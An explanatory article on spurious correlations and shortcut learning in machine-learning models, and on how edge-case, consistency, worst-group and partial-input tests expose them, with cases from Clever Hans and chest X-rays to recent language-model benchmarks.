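# Detecting spurious correlations and hidden failures in AI models with edge-case and consistency tests

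## Spurious correlations and why ordinary test scores miss them

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between the right answer and some property of the input that the task is not about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that identifies cows by detecting grass. It labels most cows correctly because most photographs of cows have grass in them, but it fails on a cow on a beach. Similar links occur in text, medical images and the preference data that developers use to train chatbots. An ordinary test score rarely exposes the problem. Researchers look for it with behavioural tests, in which they deliberately choose or alter inputs and check whether the outputs change as they should.

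### How a held-out test works

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Instead of writing its rule by hand, developers collect examples with known answers, set some aside at random as the *held-out test set*, and train the model on the rest. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match most of the known answers. Because the test examples were not used in training, a high score on them rules out the possibility that the model merely memorised the training examples.

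A random split gives the training and test sets the same statistical make-up, including any accidental patterns. If 95% of the cows in the training set stand on grass, so do about 95% of the cows in the test set, and a model that detects grass scores nearly as well as one that detects cows. Grass here is a *spurious feature*, a property of the input that correlates with the right answer in the data but is not what the task is about. A *shortcut* is a learned decision rule that relies on such a feature.

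In a very small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes appeared elsewhere it dropped to random guessing, because it had learned to go by location. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Test pictures with the same layout can't show which of these rules the network learned, no matter how many are used.

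In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a planted feature can change a test score. They removed the word "honestly" from a set of Yelp reviews, then put it back at rates that rose steadily with the star rating, from none of the one-star reviews and a quarter of the two-star reviews to all of the five-star reviews. They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to predict the stars. It got 63.4% right on a test set with the same pattern and 36.4% on one with the pattern reversed. On a second dataset, with four emotions to choose from, the figures were 91.4% and 20.3%. If all five Yelp ratings are equally common, the rule "five stars if the word is there, one star if not" scores 40% on the first Yelp test and zero on the second.

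### A correlation in the data, and reliance by the model

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give a formal definition. Write Y for the label and A for some attribute of the input. The pair (y, a) is a spurious correlation when

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

or in words, when knowing that the input has attribute a changes the chance that the answer is y. One of their examples comes from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Pairs with the word "never" are contradictions unusually often. The odds ratio is 2.86, meaning that the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high with the word as without it. If a third of the pairs without the word are contradictions (odds of 1 to 2), the chance with the word comes to about 59%.

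Taken literally, the formula is too broad. The word "awful" correlates with low ratings in film reviews, and a model is right to use it. Ravuru and Srivastava ran into this problem themselves when their statistical filter passed ten features in each of two sentiment collections, with mean odds ratios of about 5, and these were ordinary sentiment words. The definition must therefore also require that the feature is not what the task is about, which is a human judgement that no statistic from the dataset can supply.

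The formula also measures only the data, so it can flag features that a model doesn't rely on. A model *relies* on a feature if changing the feature changes the model's output, which has to be tested by experiment. Ravuru and Srivastava did this by editing features out of sentences while keeping the meaning. Of the ten MNLI features that had passed their filter, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a related model with stronger pretraining, relied on only six, although both had learned the task from the same sentence pairs. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it had an odds ratio of 10.01.

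### Clever Hans

The best-known case of getting right answers for the wrong reasons predates computers. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse called Hans that answered sums and calendar questions by tapping a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans on the same kinds of problem both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did, as he describes in his 1907 book *Clever Hans*. With number cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. For addition, two people each whispered one number into the horse's ear. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right when neither knew the total, and 29 of 31 when they did.

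The horse also had to see the questioner. With large blinders on, Hans was right 89% of the time when the questioner was in view and 6% when not. Earlier coverings had been too small or too loose, which led several observers to conclude that Hans needed no visual signs. Pfungst eventually noticed that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question, then gave a tiny, unintentional upward jerk of the head when the taps reached the right number. He checked this by giving the signals deliberately. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20.

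Von Osten's exhibitions had the same flaw as a held-out test set. The questions were new each time, but the person asking them nearly always knew the answer.

### The pneumonia detector

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) report a medical counterpart in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

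Pneumonia was far more common in the training images from Mount Sinai (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%). Ranking the images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the joint model on each hospital's images separately, so that knowing the hospital was no help, its AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

Models trained on data from one hospital also scored lower at the other. The NIH model's score fell from 0.750 at NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai model's score fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at NIH. Neither model's score fell significantly in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so a real drop could easily have gone unnoticed.

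A lower score at a new hospital can have other causes, such as different patients or labelling habits. To isolate the effect of prevalence, the team drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The sets had the same overall rate of pneumonia and differed only in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-out images, same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
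|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates are equal, the two scores agree. As the gap between the rates grows, the held-out score rises and the Indiana score falls. The margins of error on the Indiana figures are wide, but a developer who picked the model with the best held-out score would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

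Retellings of this case, including the one by Geirhos and colleagues, often feature a metal token that radiology technicians place at the edge of the image. The evidence for the token is more indirect than these retellings suggest. It showed up in heatmaps from a separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The token was hardly necessary even for that network, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The pneumonia model very probably exploited differences between hospitals, but nobody established which marks it used.

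### Why training settles on simple cues

A training algorithm has no information about what the task is supposed to be, so it can use any feature that reduces errors. This explains why a model can learn a shortcut, but not why it so often relies on the shortcut instead of the proper feature when both are available.

Shah and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), tested this with images made of two halves. One half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the other showed a photograph of a car or a truck. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to classify the image. The networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph didn't change their answers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles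 all gave the same result. On artificial data with features ranging from simple to complex, scrambling the simplest feature lowered the AUC to 0.5, while scrambling all the others left it at 1.0.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved how this happens in a small network. Two inputs are each +1 or −1, and the label is +1 when they differ and −1 when they agree, so neither input is useful alone. A third input equals the label except in a fraction λ of cases. Early in training, the weight on this third input grows exponentially. The network soon gets the great majority of examples right by a wide margin. Because training works by correcting errors, it then does little to teach the network the true rule.

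When λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the third input matches the label and to 0% where it doesn't. This happens even with enough examples to teach the network the true rule if the shortcut were absent. The evidence for a constant λ is only preliminary and suggests a milder effect, in which the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut.

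Another explanation treats learning as compression. In the theory of Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, a rule costs L bits to write down, plus an average of D extra bits per example for predicting less well than the best possible rule. With N examples the total is L + N·D, and training tends towards the rule with the lowest total. A shortcut has a small L and, usually, a larger D. Setting the two totals equal gives the number of examples at which the right rule becomes the cheaper one:

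N = (L_right − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_right)

Suppose the right rule takes 1,000 more bits to write down than the shortcut and saves a tenth of a bit per example. The shortcut then gives the shorter total description for datasets of up to 10,000 examples. If the shortcut predicts just as well as the right rule, the right rule saves nothing per example, and no amount of further data of the same kind will help, which fits the result with digits and photographs. Marty and colleagues also predict that more data can sometimes do harm, because very large datasets can make it worthwhile to learn complicated spurious features, such as a long list of watermarks, that take too many bits to be worth learning from smaller datasets.

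Networks can rely on simple features even when others predict better. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), networks used a few coarse components of the image although the fine detail was more predictive. The training method also affects which features a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) tested this by adding a spurious pixel to images of digits. Standard stochastic gradient descent learned the digits better than a newer method called Muon when the pixel was faint, but worse when it was bright, because gradient descent favours whichever feature dominates while Muon learns both at once.

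Several research communities study spurious correlations under different names, and Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that these communities mostly cite their own work. "Shortcut learning" and "Clever Hans effect" both refer to a model's reliance on such correlations, and "simplicity bias" refers to one of its causes. "Group robustness" is the goal of good accuracy in every subgroup of the examples, and researchers usually measure it by the accuracy in the worst subgroup.

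### The oracle problem

To catch a shortcut, a tester needs inputs in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the right answer. A program can easily crop, rewrite or generate thousands of inputs, but finding the right answers is harder. Software testers call any means of deciding whether an output is correct an *oracle*, and the lack of one the oracle problem. Zech and colleagues had this problem even with ordinary X-rays. For Mount Sinai, they had 405 hand-labelled radiology reports, and a language program inferred labels for the rest, more liberally than the labelling at the other hospitals. Some inputs, such as pictures of white noise, have no right answer at all, which is why Geirhos and colleagues require a good test to have a "well-defined intended solution".

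Testers can get around this problem in three ways. First, they can use cases whose answer they already know, such as a cow on a beach, which should still be labeled a cow. Second, they can check whether the model's answers to related inputs agree. For example, deleting "honestly" from a review should not change its predicted rating, even if nobody knows the correct rating. A rule of this kind is called a metamorphic relation. A model can still pass such a test by being wrong both times. Third, they can give the same input to several models. If the question has one right answer and the models disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on the same data can learn the same shortcuts. BERT and RoBERTa, for example, had six shortcuts in common.

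## Edge cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer

An edge-case test uses inputs on which a suspected shortcut and the correct rule give different answers. An *edge case* is a rare or extreme input, or one that combines features that rarely occur together, such as the cow on a beach. Testers can search existing data for such inputs or write new ones, but they need to have a particular shortcut in mind either way.

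### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels in 1,000 test photographs. In 950 of them, the cows are on grass and the camels are on sand, and the classifier gets 931 (98%) right. In the other 50, the backgrounds are swapped, and it gets 15 (30%) right. Its overall accuracy is 94.6%. A classifier that went only by the background would get all 50 of the swapped photographs wrong but would score slightly higher overall, at 95.0%.

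The 30% figure comes from only 50 photographs, so its 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) is wide, from 19% to 44%. The interval for the overall accuracy is 93.0% to 95.8%. Even 44% is far below 98%, so the classifier clearly does worse on the unusual photographs, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many unusual photographs, or 200. If they make up 5% of the data, the tester needs a random test set of about 4,000 to get that many, so testers often write or collect edge cases on purpose.

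A model may also score low on edge cases because unusual inputs are harder. Its mistakes can help show whether it is using a shortcut. Suppose a sentence pair from MNLI contains "never" but the right answer is "neutral". A model with the negation shortcut should answer "contradiction", whereas a model that finds the pair difficult might equally well answer "entailment" (that the second sentence follows from the first). Ravuru and Srivastava therefore count how often the model gives the label that the feature points to when the feature is present but that label is wrong, and compare this with how often it gives the same label when the feature is absent. They treat a significant excess only as a reason for further testing, because some other property that accompanies the feature could be responsible.

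### Worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied this kind of breakdown to three tasks. They divided the examples into groups, one for each combination of a spurious feature a and a label y, and reported the accuracy in the group where the model did worst:

worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over all groups (a, y), of P(prediction = y | a, y)

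One of the tasks used Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The other tasks were to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men, and to classify the sentence pairs in MNLI, where negation words are associated with the contradiction label.

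| Task | Spurious feature | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | Gender | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The same networks got at least 99.9% of the training examples right even in their worst group. They had memorized the exceptions without learning a rule that covered new ones, so breaking down training accuracy by group would not have shown the failure.

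Average accuracy is also a poor guide for choosing between models. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, the Waterbirds network averaged 93.8% accuracy but only 6.7% on its worst group. On the hair-colour task, a stronger penalty on large weights raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 37.8%.

Worst-group accuracy is imprecise when the worst group is small. In the MNLI validation set that Ravuru and Srivastava used, the worst group is the neutral pairs with a negation word. It has only 87 examples, so each one changes the group's accuracy by more than a percentage point. BERT got 62.07% of them right, and a single model with that score has a confidence interval of about 52% to 72%. Three different methods for reducing RoBERTa's reliance on shortcuts tied at 77.01% because each averaged 67 correct answers out of 87.

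The lowest of several noisy measurements also tends to be too low. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 16 separate groups of 50 examples, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 82%. This effect is smaller when each group has more examples and larger when there are more groups.

### Toxic comments

CivilComments is a collection of reader comments on online articles, which crowdworkers labelled as toxic or not. Classifiers trained on such data can learn to treat any mention of some identities as a sign of toxicity. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for models that face unfamiliar data, includes a version with 133,782 test comments. This version splits the comments that mention each of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White) into toxic and non-toxic, which gives 16 overlapping groups. The smallest group has 520 comments.

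Results need to be split by label because a classifier can be equally accurate on two groups but make opposite errors. Suppose it correctly classifies 90% of the comments that mention each of two religions. The errors could all be harmless comments flagged as toxic for one religion and toxic comments missed for the other.

Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on this task and measured an average accuracy of 92.59% and a worst-group accuracy of 58.97%. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was lower, at 55.66%, although it had relied on fewer shortcuts than BERT in MNLI.

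The shortcut from identity to toxicity doesn't explain the whole 34-point gap. BERT's worst group was *toxic* comments that mention Christians, which a model that treated identity words as toxic would classify correctly. Two other explanations fit this result better. Toxic comments are a minority in the data, so a model can do well on average by favouring the label "not toxic". Mentions of Christians may also make the model more likely to choose that label, because only 9% of the test comments that mention Christians are toxic, compared with 32% of those that mention Black people.

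The baseline experiments in *WILDS* support the first explanation. A smaller version of BERT had an accuracy of 92.2% on average and 56.0% in its worst group. Training it on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, with no information about identities, raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% and lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points.

The suspected shortcut shows up more clearly in models trained to balance errors on toxic and non-toxic comments. These models wrongly flagged 28% of the harmless comments that mention Black people, 27% of those that mention White people and 24% of those that mention LGBTQ people, but only 7% of those that mention Christians. This difference isn't conclusive, since the crowdworkers may have disagreed more about some of these topics than about others. A tester should therefore look at all 16 figures, because the lowest one alone isn't enough to identify which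 shortcut, if any, produced it.

### HANS

When the existing data contains too few edge cases, testers can write their own. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* because they suspected that models trained on MNLI answered "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. In the MNLI training set, 2,158 pairs support this shortcut and 261 contradict it. Of the contradicting pairs, 133 have a negation in the first sentence only, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut about negation while still using the first.

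Their test set, HANS, covers a broad version of the shortcut and two narrower ones:

| Name | The second sentence is assumed to follow if it consists of | Pair on which this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | words from the first sentence, in any order | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the first sentence | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. |
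| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the first sentence | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. |

For each version of the shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which it is right and five on which it is wrong. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose vocabulary that made the sentences plausible, because a model could otherwise reject "The book read the student" as absurd without working out the grammar. Where a template depended on how a particular verb behaves, they used only verbs that occur in the relevant patterns at least 50 times in the MNLI training set, so unfamiliar vocabulary was an unlikely cause of failure.

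The shortcut is right on half the pairs, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested, including BERT, were almost always right on that half but mostly scored below 10% on the other. BERT was wrong on every pair that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the test in 2026 with newly trained copies of BERT and RoBERTa. BERT scored 52.41% overall and RoBERTa 74.48%. The breakdown is more informative:

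| Pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, shortcut wrong | 9.53% | 80.51% |
| Subsequence, shortcut wrong | 1.44% | 30.23% |
| Constituent, shortcut wrong | 5.33% | 40.67% |
| All pairs, including those where the shortcut is right | 52.41% | 74.48% |

BERT's overall score is close to that of a model that always answers "entailment". RoBERTa improved mainly on lexical overlap and still failed most edge cases of the other two kinds. Its estimated probability of entailment fell when Ravuru and Srivastava edited sentences to remove shared words, so even its 80.51% score doesn't mean that it ignored overlap. A test that counts only right and wrong answers can miss a shortcut that influences a model's answers without deciding all of them.

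Ravuru and Srivastava trained three copies of each model, which differed only in the random choices made during training. The BERT copies' accuracy varied little on ordinary MNLI pairs (a standard deviation of 0.19 points) but widely on the lexical-overlap edge cases (9.78 points). A developer who retrains a model therefore has to repeat the edge-case test, even if the ordinary score hasn't changed.

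### CheckList

HANS tests one family of shortcuts in one task. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a general procedure called CheckList for writing such tests. The tester draws up a grid. The rows are abilities that the task requires, such as vocabulary, negation, handling of names and the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple inputs with known right answers.
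- An *invariance test* makes a change that should leave the output as it was.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the output in a stated direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

Invariance and directional tests check metamorphic relations, so they work on unlabelled text. For minimum functionality tests, CheckList has templates such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", which a program fills from word lists to produce sentences like "I didn't love the food."

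In November 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment-analysis services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. All three failed some very simple tests. The results are weak evidence about the companies' current products, but they show what each type of test can find.

| Type of test | Example | Microsoft failures | Google failures | Amazon failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not be negative | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
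| Invariance | Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not change its sentiment | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Directional expectation | Adding "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained on film reviews. BERT correctly rated 91.5% of the ordinary validation sentences that contain a negation, and RoBERTa 93.9%. But BERT failed 84.8% of the tests like the one about the plane. RoBERTa failed only 7.2% of those, but it failed 30.2% of the tests in which other words separate the negation from what it negates, such as "I don't think, given my history with airplanes, that this is an amazing staff." Sorting a test set by whether sentences contain "not" would have missed these failures, because the rating of a sentence with "not" in it doesn't always depend on that word.

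Ribeiro and colleagues then measured how much the procedure helps testers. They gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to find faults in a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. People with no guidance found an average of 2.2 serious faults, those with the list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had the templates found 6.2. The templates raised the number of examples per test from 5 to 198 but added less than one serious fault, so most of the benefit came from knowing what to test. In a five-hour session, the method also helped the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service find many faults that its own extensive testing had missed.

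### Where edge cases come from

Software testers have long checked *boundary values*, the inputs on either side of the point where the right answer changes. If a benefit is open to people aged 18 and over, they test ages 17 and 18. With a language model, it is also worth checking whether the answer changes at a point where it should stay the same.

For example, a question that spread on social media in February 2026 asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but many chatbots recommended walking. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with downloadable weights on versions of the question, with distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they also asked about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

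For the car wash, the answer should be "drive" at every distance. Instead, all seven models' preference for walking fell with distance, much as it did for the coffee shop. Six switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, so it would pass the original question. But its preference also varied with distance, and it favoured walking only weakly even for a coffee shop 10 metres away. Li and colleagues conclude that it gave the right answer because of this weak preference for walking, and that the need to bring the car was only one influence on its answer.

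*Rare combinations* of conditions are another source of edge cases. A rule of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B" has three yes-or-no conditions, which give eight combinations, and everyday cases may cover only two or three of them. A tester can list all eight and work out the right answers mechanically, which solves the oracle problem.

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested language models on rules of this kind. Their company, Aethis, is deploying a rule engine as an alternative to language models for such decisions, so they have an interest in finding failures. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 scenarios right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. When they repeated each of the seven failed scenarios ten times, the model failed all 70 repeats, so the errors were systematic. By April, a model with the same name was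 failing only about one scenario in the set. Edge-case results for a model that runs on a company's own servers can go out of date without any announcement, so testers need to record the date as well as the model's name.

On 20 insurance scenarios written to be difficult, GPT-5.4 made no errors at its low reasoning setting. Three other configurations, including one that used Anthropic's strongest available model, failed the same scenario, so agreement between models would have been misleading there.

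*Negation* is useful because one short word can reverse the right answer while leaving nearly all the other text unchanged. A model that relies on topic or shared words will tend to miss the reversal. Testers also get negation wrong. Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, adapted CheckList to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One of their rules is that adding a negation should reverse the answer. To illustrate it, they take a question about whether it would be "common" to find a penguin in Miami and change "common" to "not uncommon". The two negations cancel out, so the answer should stay "no", and a model that followed the rule would be wrong.

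### Edge-case suites for recent language models

If a test contains only edge cases, a model that always recommends driving gets the car-wash question right without considering where the car needs to be. To rule this out, Li and colleagues wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of scenarios. In each pair, an unstated constraint applies in one version, and a small edit removes it in the other. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for instance, removes the constraint that the object is too heavy to carry. Five people judged each version, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the right choice for each version and the pair passed other checks. They finalized the texts before showing them to any model.

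Write p_A for how often a model chooses the cautious action, the one that respects the constraint, when the constraint applies. Write p_R for how often it makes the same choice when the constraint is gone. The score is the difference, which they call selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always chooses the cautious action has a perfect p_A but a selectivity of 0. Li and colleagues tested ten models, with seven answers to each version. Five of them are shown here with the human raters:

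| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 (0.82 to 0.92) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 (0.75 to 0.89) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 (0.74 to 0.89) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 (0.52 to 0.70) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 (0.31 to 0.51) |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the edge cases alone and fourth on selectivity, although the intervals of the leading models overlap. All ten models applied a nonexistent constraint more often than they missed a real one. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the judgements behind it also determined which pairs stayed in the test.

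A remedy can also look better than it is when the counterpart is missing. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on a separate set of edge cases but slightly lowered its selectivity on CORE-100. Simpson and colleagues saw a similar result with a prompt meant to stop Claude Opus 4.6 from overlooking exemptions, which reduced wrongly rejected cases from 7 to 4 but introduced 20 wrongly accepted ones.

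Models still miss some constraints more often than others. On the separate set, 14 models chose correctly 84.2% of the time on average, but only 61.5% when something had to be physically present at the destination, like the car at the car wash. *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of brainteasers in which the usual answer is wrong, reports 40% average accuracy on questions with implicit physical constraints.

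These percentages depend heavily on the choice of questions. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built SaliTrap, a suite of 1,145 questions in which numbers and practical details distract from the fact that the plan can't work. One such plan is to light a lighter 50 metres under water. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 avoided it 45.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.5%, although it had respected the constraint in practically every trial of CORE-100.

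Part of the difference may come from the format, since CORE-100 offers two options and SaliTrap requires a free-form answer. The selection of questions also matters. Wu and colleagues tested each candidate question on a strong model, kept those it failed, and had another model rewrite the rest to hide the trap better. They state that the suite is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Because every question contains a trap, the suite also can't measure how often a model objects to a good plan.

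Testers can instead decide what each case should test before they see how models respond. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a set of difficult requests based on 50 plans written by five researchers. Each plan specified the misleading surface of the request, the failure it was meant to provoke and a list of "forbidden shortcuts". Language models wrote most of the requests from these plans. The researchers then dropped nine drafts that were too obvious, repeated others or were likely to make the intended failure hard to distinguish from an ordinary safety refusal.

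Testers can't plan edge cases for shortcuts that nobody suspects. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) describes a sentiment classifier that rated a disappointed film review as positive because it mentioned Spielberg. The classifier rated the same review as negative when "Lee" replaced "Spielberg". In reviews of kitchen goods, brand names such as Pyrex and Cuisinart were among the likely shortcuts. A tester checking negation, typing errors and place names would have had no reason to try any of these words.

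## Tests with the relevant information removed

A removal test can show that a shortcut exists before anyone knows what it is. The tester removes the part of the input that a competent solver would need, such as the X-ray in a question about an X-ray, and measures the model's score on what is left. The score should fall to chance. If it doesn't, something else in the input contains information about the answer.

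Testers can train a new model, called a *partial-input baseline*, on only part of the input. They can also give the finished model a blank or masked input. When the relevant and irrelevant information can't be separated, they can train a model to predict the irrelevant part, such as the make of the scanner.

### The chance level

With k possible answers, random guessing scores 1/k. This is the right chance level only if the answers are equally common. Suppose a test has three labels, which make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the examples. Guessing at random scores 33%, and guessing each label as often as it occurs scores 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54%. Always giving the commonest label scores 70%, and a model can learn to do that with no useful input at all. The score to beat is therefore

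chance level = the maximum, over all labels y, of P(Y = y)

With 400 examples, sampling error is about 4.5 points either way, so a score of 80% would be evidence of a shortcut, but a score of 72% would not.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that three models, tested without images, scored 51% on one task by answering "0" to every question and 43% on another by answering "3" to every question.

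High accuracy is especially misleading when every question has the same correct answer. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked a text-only model 452 questions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, without providing the X-rays. It got 91.8% right, but the finding was present every time, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. On a larger set that included both "yes" and "no" cases, they reported the model's *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of its accuracy on each kind of case. It was 49.4%, and giving the same answer every time would have scored 50%.

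Chance also distorts comparisons between scores with and without the image. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) subtracts the chance level c from both:

retention = (score without image − c) / (score with image − c)

Two image benchmarks looked alike on the plain ratio, at 0.83 and 0.85. After the correction they came out at 0.27 and 0.66.

### Sentence pairs with one sentence missing

Partial-input baselines became widely known in 2018 through work on sentence pairs. In SNLI, a collection similar to MNLI, crowdworkers read a photo caption (the premise) and wrote three sentences (hypotheses): one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Nobody should be able to tell which hypothesis belongs to which category without seeing the premise.

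In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, using only the hypotheses. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI examples and about 53% of MNLI examples. Always guessing the most common label would be right on 34.3% and about 35%, respectively.

The clues came from the workers' habits. To write a false sentence, they often added a negation or mentioned a cat, since many of the photos showed dogs. For a sentence that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose, which also made it longer. For a true one, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into "There are animals outdoors."

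Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets and beat the chance level on six. On one of these, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for a model given both sentences (80.6%). On another dataset, the model gave the most common label every time and so scored 85.3%, that label's share of the dataset.

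Deleting the easy examples doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a developer removes every contradiction containing "no", the word will then appear mostly in the other two classes and become a clue to them.

### Questions about missing images

Testers can check models that accept both text and images more directly, by asking the question without the image. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *The Illusion of Readiness* on six models, using multiple-choice questions from two medical journals. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*. The questions also describe the case, and a doctor could answer some of them from the description alone.

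The team therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Each question had five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it (95% interval roughly 31% to 45%). GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without it, because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is the right response to a missing image, so testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

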